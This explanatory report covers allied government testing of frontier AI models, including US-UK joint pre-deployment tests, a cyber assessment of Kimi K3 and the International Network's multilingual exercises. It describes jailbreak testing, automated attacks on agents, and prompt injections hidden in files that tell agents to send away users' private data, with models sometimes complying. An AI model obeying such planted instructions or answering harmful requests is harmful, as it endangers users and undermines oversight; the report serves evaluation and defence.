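# US-led coordination among allies on AI safety testing, biosecurity and model evaluation

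## How governments test AI models, and what allies can coordinate

Since 2024 the United States and its allies have made a series of agreements, most of them voluntary, about testing advanced artificial intelligence. The agreements cover whose experts may examine a new model, how they should examine it, and how to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. They grew out of two international summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Around the time of the summits, several governments set up small offices to test AI models. Ten such offices later formed a network.

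This section covers tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation made before the public can use the model. Developers run evaluations too, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for governments to run their own: developers' tests follow no common standard of quality, and tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. For example, an evaluator needs to know how a nerve agent is made to judge whether a model's recipe for one would work.

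### How a test works

A company keeps an unreleased model on computers it controls, so outsiders can examine it only on terms the company accepts. In a March briefing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) said its agreements with developers provide access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the terms of service. Testers need the waiver because they have to try to trick a model out of its restrictions ("jailbreaking"), which would usually break a customer's contract. They need no such agreement to test open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download.

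The subjects of the tests have stayed fairly stable. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, British government testers examined publicly available models in April 2024 for cyber skills, chemical and biological knowledge, strength of safeguards and ability to act autonomously. American testers also look at cyber, chemical and biological risk, and they measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics.

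One example of such a test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, which the American company Scale AI developed with the US government's testers and released in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale ran about 30 frontier models through it. The models got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose, they usually answered it. Accuracy on the test is a measure of capability, and willingness to answer is a measure of safeguards. Scale's researchers were also interested in uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools such as a web search. A list of questions measures uplift only indirectly, because measuring it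 properly requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

Safeguards can hide a model's capabilities from testers. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not whether the model could explain it without the safeguards. That capability still matters because someone may later find a way around the refusal, or steal the model and remove its safeguards. Testers therefore have good reason to want a version without them, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use such a version to find out the worst the model could do, then attack the ordinary version to see how hard it is to get the same behavior from it.

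AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out multi-step tasks, complicate testing. NIST's testers built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models, and used it to study whether an attacker can hijack an agent working there. Standard security tests, they argue, often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts, so they also built a system that automatically evolves new attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model.

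Developers receive the test results in confidence and can use them to improve their safeguards. Government agencies with security duties may also receive them. The public sees less. The British testers said in their AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations that they would publish only a selection of results and keep the details of their methods confidential to prevent manipulation. According to techUK (2024), a British trade association, the institute treats its evaluations as early warnings of potential harm and does not certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe".

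### The British, American and European bodies

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the government's science department and says it has more than 100 technical staff. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, put its annual budget at about £66 million and called it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world.

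Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its access began with a promise that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made before the Bletchley summit, one of several voluntary commitments described in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, but note that the arrangement depends on developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system among the gaps in British regulation.

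The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. Until June 2025 it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation carried out in the name of national security. CAISI still tests models. The department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties are awkward for a body that is supposed to work with allies, because some of those allies write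 the regulations in question.

The centre has since changed its name again, because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, under which the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's duties in almost the same words as in 2025. Nearly all the agreements with allies use the older name, so CAISI remains the more convenient one.

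CAISI has no more power than UK AISI to compel a developer, but it has gained more partners over time. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the two older partnerships continued under updated terms, bringing the total to five developers. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It did not name the models or separate tests made before release from those made after, so the figure gives some idea of how much testing CAISI has done but little idea of how thorough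 it was.

CAISI draws on specialist knowledge from across the government through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce began in November 2024 with the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. They cover areas including nuclear and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. They help run the tests and comment on them, and the taskforce passes findings to national security agencies.

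All of this depends on CAISI, a very small office. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI receives, and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

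The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs from other testing bodies because it has legal powers. It oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American companies that offer models in Europe, but developers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model.

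### Four things to coordinate

When allied governments announce that they will work together on AI testing, they could mean access to models, test methods, findings, or the rules that follow from findings. They often fail to distinguish these in their announcements.

Access agreements specify who may test a model, which version they may test, and how long before release. An ally can get access through its own deal with the developer, as Britain has done, or with the US government's help.

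Shared testing methods specify which questions to ask, how many attempts to allow, what tools the model may use and what counts as success. These details decide the score. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists may pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way, while a tester who reads every step would catch it. Two governments whose methods differ like this could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. One remedy is shared software, and the AI Security Institute has released its testing framework for anyone to use. Another is a joint testing exercise, in which several institutes run the same evaluation on the same model and compare methods and results.

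Findings are the results of testing, such as a score, a newly discovered jailbreak, or a warning that a model can help with a particular step in building a weapon. UK AISI counts sharing findings with allies as part of its mission, though its confidentiality agreements with developers presumably limit what it can share.

The last step is setting rules. A government might delay a release, require a particular safeguard, or make companies that produce DNA check their customers. Two governments that agree on every test result can still act differently at this step if only one has a law that lets it impose such rules and the other has to ask companies to cooperate.

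Progress on testing methods, access to models or information sharing does not necessarily bring progress on the other two. An institute with excellent methods can test only publicly available models if developers don't give it access to others. Even with that access, it may be unable to share its findings with allies.

### Reasons to coordinate, and reasons not to

The most obvious benefit of cooperation is shared expertise. The United States has its weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, and Britain has the larger and better-funded testing team. Cooperation could also save work. When Scale AI became an outside evaluator for the American institute, it said developers might be able to test a model once and share the results with a whole network of institutes. Scale has an interest in saying this because it sells testing, but developers would plausibly prefer one demanding test to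 ten overlapping ones. Results would also be easier to compare. If Britain and the United States measure the same thing in the same way, a difference between two models, or between this year's results and last year's, is more likely to be real.

Governments also have reasons to keep tests secret. Once a test's questions leak, models can learn the answers in training and the test loses its value, which is why Scale withheld DualChem's questions. A leak becomes more likely as more governments hold a test. Some findings would help an attacker, and others rest on classified information. Secrecy also extends to documents that allies would need to align their own practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it to the public.

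Commercial interests are another obstacle to coordination. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and governments want their own companies to win. NIST says one of CAISI's areas of focus is shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. An ally might reasonably wonder whether a test method from CAISI is neutral, although a method that others can inspect and repeat would partly address that doubt.

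Differences between allies' laws may be the hardest problem for coordination. A developer that voluntarily lets CAISI or UK AISI test its model risks some embarrassment, but if the same findings reached the EU's AI Office, they could become evidence in an enforcement case. Developers therefore have a reason to insist on confidentiality, and they may become less willing to offer access as allies share findings more freely.

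### Washington's leverage

All five of CAISI's partners are American companies or, in the case of the London-based Google DeepMind, belong to one. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that Britain has no major developer of its own. Washington can therefore influence allied testing without a law. Companies give allies access voluntarily, and will probably put a request from their own government ahead of a foreign institute's goodwill. In September 2026, reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers pending an American review. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October that he was confident of continued access, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

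US leverage has limits. The European Union can set conditions for selling in its market without Washington's agreement, and closed models do not stay far ahead of open ones for long. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An ally shut out of American models could therefore use open ones to study roughly what the American models could do half a year before, at least on cyber tasks, but that is far too late for a pre-deployment test.

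Governments have made eight attempts to coordinate since 2024. The same four questions apply to each: what the governments proposed, who agreed to it, what they then did, and what changed as a result in a model, a safeguard or a rule. The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because when test results go only to the developer, outsiders may never learn whether a test led to a fix.

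## Joint model tests by the United States and Britain

On 1 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on behalf of their governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce said its purpose was to develop tests for the most advanced AI models together. Donelan's statement to Parliament, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), lists five things that the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to do:

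- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their activities, as far as national laws and their contracts allow.

Most of these commitments are hard for an outsider to check, because "collaborate" and "explore" can describe a great deal of work or very little. The joint test was the only firm promise. The condition about contracts probably matters more than it seems to, because confidentiality terms give developers a say in what one government can tell the other.

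The memorandum also left open how the institutes would get access to unreleased models. Britain already had some access through promises that developers had made before the Bletchley summit. Its institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it in June 2024. The British testers shared their results with the American institute, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The American institute gained its own access through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 29 August, which meant that both governments could examine the same unreleased model. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work closely with its British partner in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

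### The tests of late 2024

That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. They tested both models before release, which went further than the two countries had promised in the memorandum.

The institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They tested o1 in the first three. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the Americans with the cyber tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

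Staff began each test with practice tasks. They read through the results, looked for faults in their own prompts or software that were holding the model back, and fixed what they found before running the full set. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), in their technical report on Sonnet, explained that this brings the results closer to what real users would get once they had learned how to use the model. (US AISI was the American institute's abbreviation before it became CAISI.)

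For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a task description and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output, and the cycle repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

The institutes also gave the same tasks to models already on sale. If a new model is no better at hacking than a product people have been using for months, its release probably adds little risk. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and they compared o1 with all four of those models.

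The tests were only partly joint. The American and British institutes discussed methods and helped each other interpret the findings, but each ran its own tasks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) calls them parallel. In cybersecurity, the Americans used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The British used 47 challenges, 32 of which they had developed privately, partly so that the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. The British also gave Sonnet hints on tasks it had failed, much as a real attacker would, to find out how little human help it needed to succeed.

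The table gives the main cybersecurity and software scores from the technical reports and from NIST's summaries, the second of which is *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The scores are now of historical interest, since far stronger models have followed.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
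| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Each hacking score is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. On the machine-learning tasks, 0% means that the model being worked on did not improve, and 100% means that it improved as much as the best human entry.

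The two institutes' cyber results differed. Sonnet scored slightly below the best comparison model on the American challenges (32.5% against 35%) and slightly above it on the British apprentice-level tasks (36% against 29%). The gaps were larger for o1, which did better than the best comparison model on the American challenges and worse on the British ones. Much of this variation is probably noise. Each of Sonnet's gaps amounts to a single task, out of 40 in the American test and only 14 in the British one. NIST concluded that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models overall, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others could.

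Some scores also changed between the two tests. The upgraded Sonnet was the subject of the first test and a comparison model in the second. Its score on the British apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% to 46%, while its score on the American machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to no more than 49%. The British used 13 apprentice-level tasks in the second test instead of 14, and changes in prompts or tools may explain some of the rest. A government that wanted to limit models' hacking ability could not have relied on scores this unstable.

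The detailed results give a fair idea of what 2024 models could not do. Each American challenge has a recorded time for the first human team to solve it in competition. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) list 16 challenges that took the first team longer than 75 minutes, and none of the five models solved any of them.

### The biological results

Only the American results from the biological testing are public. The British institute said in both cases that it was not publishing its findings in this area "at this time".

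The Americans used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. They chose it because models already did about as well as experts on many tests of textbook knowledge, so a slightly higher score on one of those would have told them little about risk. They used five of its eight parts:

- reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences (600 questions)
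- planning molecular cloning, the multi-step work of making recombinant DNA (33 questions)
- understanding and correcting laboratory protocols (108 questions)
- interpreting figures from research papers (181 questions)
- interpreting tables from research papers (244 questions).

The institute considered the questions on sequences, cloning and protocols the most relevant to biological risk because they cover the core tasks in laboratory work with biological agents.

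LAB-Bench includes scores from PhD-level biologists, so models can be compared with experts. The biologists had software to help them with the questions on sequences and cloning, so the institute gave the models a programming environment with standard biology packages for those two parts. Because the biologists could skip questions and the models could not, the institute credited the biologists with the expected score from a random guess on each skipped question, which is a quarter of a point if there are four options.

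Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. Without the software, it scored well below the experts on sequences. The software made no clear difference on cloning.

OpenAI's o1 appeared weaker than the experts on every part except tables, where it was about equal. With the software, it came close to them on sequences. It matched them on cloning when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. This matters for risk because a patient user can do the same cheaply.

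The institute then checked whether the multiple-choice format was helping the models, since a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options without knowing the right one. It rewrote 200 of the questions on sequences so that the models had to produce the answer themselves. Scores generally fell. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, and the testers gave these no credit. So multiple choice probably overstated what o1 could do, and the strict marking of the rewritten questions probably understated it.

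The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* said that the Sonnet results raised "alarming questions" about the state of AI safety, and pointed to the model's scores with biology software. This relies heavily on one part of the benchmark, since Sonnet was well behind the experts on three of the other four. The American institute was more cautious. Its questions covered ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons, and it said it was still uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk. It suggested laboratory studies of uplift. Multiple-choice questions are most useful when a model does badly on them, because a large gap in knowledge is some reassurance. Once a model reaches the level of an expert, they can't show whether it would help someone in a laboratory.

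### The partnership after the change of US administration

The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025 and gave it new priorities, but the work with Britain continued. That September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited evaluations that CAISI completed with UK AISI with concrete security improvements at both companies. The two governments also signed a broader technology agreement that year. Axios reported that CAISI's updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI reflect the president's AI action plan and the Commerce Secretary's directives to the centre.

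In May 2026 Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and UK AISI and announced them together. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the collaboration includes testing the company's frontier models, assessing safeguards and reducing risks to national security and public safety. With CAISI, Microsoft will also work on adversarial assessment, which involves probing a system for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and possible failures. The two plan to develop shared datasets, frameworks and procedures that other testers can reproduce. With UK AISI, Microsoft will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* adds research on how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts.

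Two such agreements let a company work with each government on what that government does best, but they are not a joint test. Microsoft did not announce that the two institutes would examine any of its models together or exchange results. Whether they do depends on the 2024 memorandum and the confidentiality terms in each agreement.

Two months later, the institutes published another joint evaluation, this time of a Chinese model. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the files needed to run the model independently, by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, gave one set of results under both institutes' names, whereas the 2024 reports had kept American and British scores separate. Kimi K3 also fitted the original promise of a joint test on a "publicly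 accessible model" more literally than Sonnet or o1 had.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

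The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institutes estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models had done so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They added that the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, did not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had put there on purpose.

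These scores also show how quickly the 2024 scores went out of date, although a competition challenge and a simulated network are not strictly comparable. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models. They had also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, so the gap between those models and Kimi K3 reflects underlying ability. Members of the public would get less help from the American models with the safeguards on.

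### What the tests produced, and whether they affected a release

The partnership's most visible products are its reports, which describe methods and scores in enough detail for other researchers to criticise them. It has also led to shared infrastructure, which the memorandum had called for. For the test of o1, the American institute rebuilt both Cybench and its machine-learning tasks to work with Inspect, free testing software made by Britain's AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes now use Inspect too.

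Repairs are a more direct benefit, and the best evidence of them is the security improvements of 2025, which the companies announced and attributed to the institutes' work. The public record does not link the 2024 tests to any product change. Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings before they released Sonnet and o1, and may have used them, but the institutes' summaries do not describe any resulting fix.

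The summaries also mention no delay or other change to either release, though a company could have postponed a launch by a few days or adjusted a safeguard without telling anyone. The institutes did not present the tests as a condition of release. They wrote in both technical reports that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". For o1, they tested an early version that did not yet have the full set of protections OpenAI planned for the public one, so their results could not have shown how well the released model would resist misuse.

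The public also learned the results too late to influence either launch. The institutes published their report on Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic released it, and their report on o1 came 13 days after that model's release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report the company published on the day of the o1 launch, mentioned that the two institutes had carried out evaluations but said that these were "not included in this report".

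Moonshot's plans for Kimi K3 do not seem to have changed either. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the company later released the weights, as it had announced before the institutes published their assessment. Neither government can take back released weights, so the assessment is mainly useful as a warning to people who defend networks.

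### How much assurance a short, voluntary test gives

One of critics' two main complaints about these arrangements is that the tests may be too shallow. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the British institute had received only "shallow access" for its test of June 2024, since Anthropic would otherwise have said so, and noted that Anthropic seemed to have kept its own techniques for getting past the model's refusals for internal use. An outside tester in that position could easily miss a dangerous capability that users would eventually find, since they have far more time and can use techniques invented later. The government's test might then do some harm by reassuring people.

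The institutes largely conceded this in their 2024 reports. They had limited time with each model, and wrote that real users would probably find ways to get more out of it than they had. They also spent much less on each task than a person would charge to do it, so a determined user with a larger budget might have got better results. The version of o1 they received often made mistakes when using tools or formatting its output. They adapted their software to help the model recover, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had.

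The two institutes replied that early, partial measurements are still worth having and improve with practice. They called the findings preliminary and planned longer tests after release. They could also point to better access later. UK AISI said in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it "in-depth model access" for the safeguards work of 2025, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. This reasonably answers the complaint about shallow access, at least for those two companies and that project. It is also fairly good evidence that cooperation can get testers something useful.

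Better access does not address the other complaint, which is that the companies can stop cooperating. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that according to the Financial Times this had caused concern inside the British government. The reports that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers appeared later that month. An institute that depends on voluntary access may therefore be unable to test the model it is most worried about.

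Laws that compelled access would address this complaint, but they would not by themselves produce longer tests or better questions. In their summary of the Sonnet test, the institutes noted that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective, and that approaches to acceptable use vary between jurisdictions, including the United States and Britain. Even with equal access to a model and identical tests, the two governments could still disagree about whether it should have answered a request.

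## The ten-member network of AI institutes

While the United States and Britain were arranging their first joint tests, they were also planning a larger group with other allies. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They said they might share information about models, monitor harms and incidents, and create evaluations and datasets together. They also expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

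The network began work in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, each represented by its AI safety institute or a similar government office. Germany and Italy signed the statement at the Seoul meeting but are not members in their own right, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

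The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the launch, and the American institute became the Network's first chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, Washington hoped to address pressing problems in AI safety and to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". So the Biden administration already had both commercial and safety reasons for the Network.

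The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- testing, including common best practices and possibly joint exercises
- guidance, such as shared approaches to interpreting test results
- inclusion, which means sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

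The four commitments are loose. The members "plan to" carry out each one "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement sets no deadlines, does not oblige anyone to share a particular result, and does not mention access to unreleased models.

The members also agreed in San Francisco that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. They set out a research agenda on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), and governments and charities pledged more than $11 million towards it. That total seems to include only the first year of South Korea's four-year pledge of $7.2 million.

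A week after the launch, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the American institute's future could hamper this cooperation. The United States had just elected a new president, who could reorganise the institute that chaired the Network.

### Three joint testing exercises

Between November 2024 and July 2025 the Network published three joint testing exercises.

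| Published | Led by | Models | Subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14, in the general knowledge test |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards, cybersecurity | 10, in the safeguards test |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Two unnamed models in each strand | Agents: fraud and data leaks, cybersecurity | 9, in the fraud and leaks test |

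In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean testers met every week in October and November 2024 to run three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model made by Meta. They knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but this didn't matter much because they wanted to learn how to test together.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that when Singapore, Britain and the United States tested a model on school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they shared their code and read through the answers together, they found that their software extracted final answers differently and that they had set different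 limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The reading test included questions that the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would invent an answer. The Americans got a score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, not because anyone made a mistake. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time writing detailed instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the other scores are probably closer to what a casual user would get.

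The American team also ran the general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model scored highest in English and much lower in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, so the test may have understated the model's ability in other languages. Members concluded that they should involve native speakers next time.

The network's members published their second testing exercise for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then made their own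 judgement, which took precedence.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) found that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, although every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

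The automated judge was less reliable than the testers wanted, disagreeing with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreement rates are about as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. The judge typically erred by accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and suggested taking legal advice. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

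Local law also affected the results. Canada's reviewers had translated the Cantonese prompts for a Hong Kong audience but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. In that setting, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so.

The second exercise also covered cybersecurity. Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges the Americans had used on Sonnet and o1, and on a benchmark supplied by France. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks, and the United States and Singapore helped with the analysis. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says that agreeing on prompts beforehand made the results quicker to review than those in November.

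### The exercise on agents

The third exercise moved on to testing AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced it in July 2025, when the Network was meeting in Vancouver. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

In Singapore's strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks asked for something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained an attacker's instructions, such as to send away the user's private data. A third group was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as a request to send information to someone who had the same name as another contact.

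*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a mean pass rate of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. Both were well below the rates for chat answers in the second exercise, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks were different.

The pass rates are also hard to interpret because they mix safety with competence. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused or couldn't work its tools, and such failures were common (around 30% in English). Incompetence could also help an agent pass. In some Farsi tasks, the agents resisted the attacker's hidden instructions better than in English, apparently because they were bad at following any Farsi instructions. The Canadian team that studied Farsi expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

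The two automated judges did worse at evaluating agents than they had at evaluating chat. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless.

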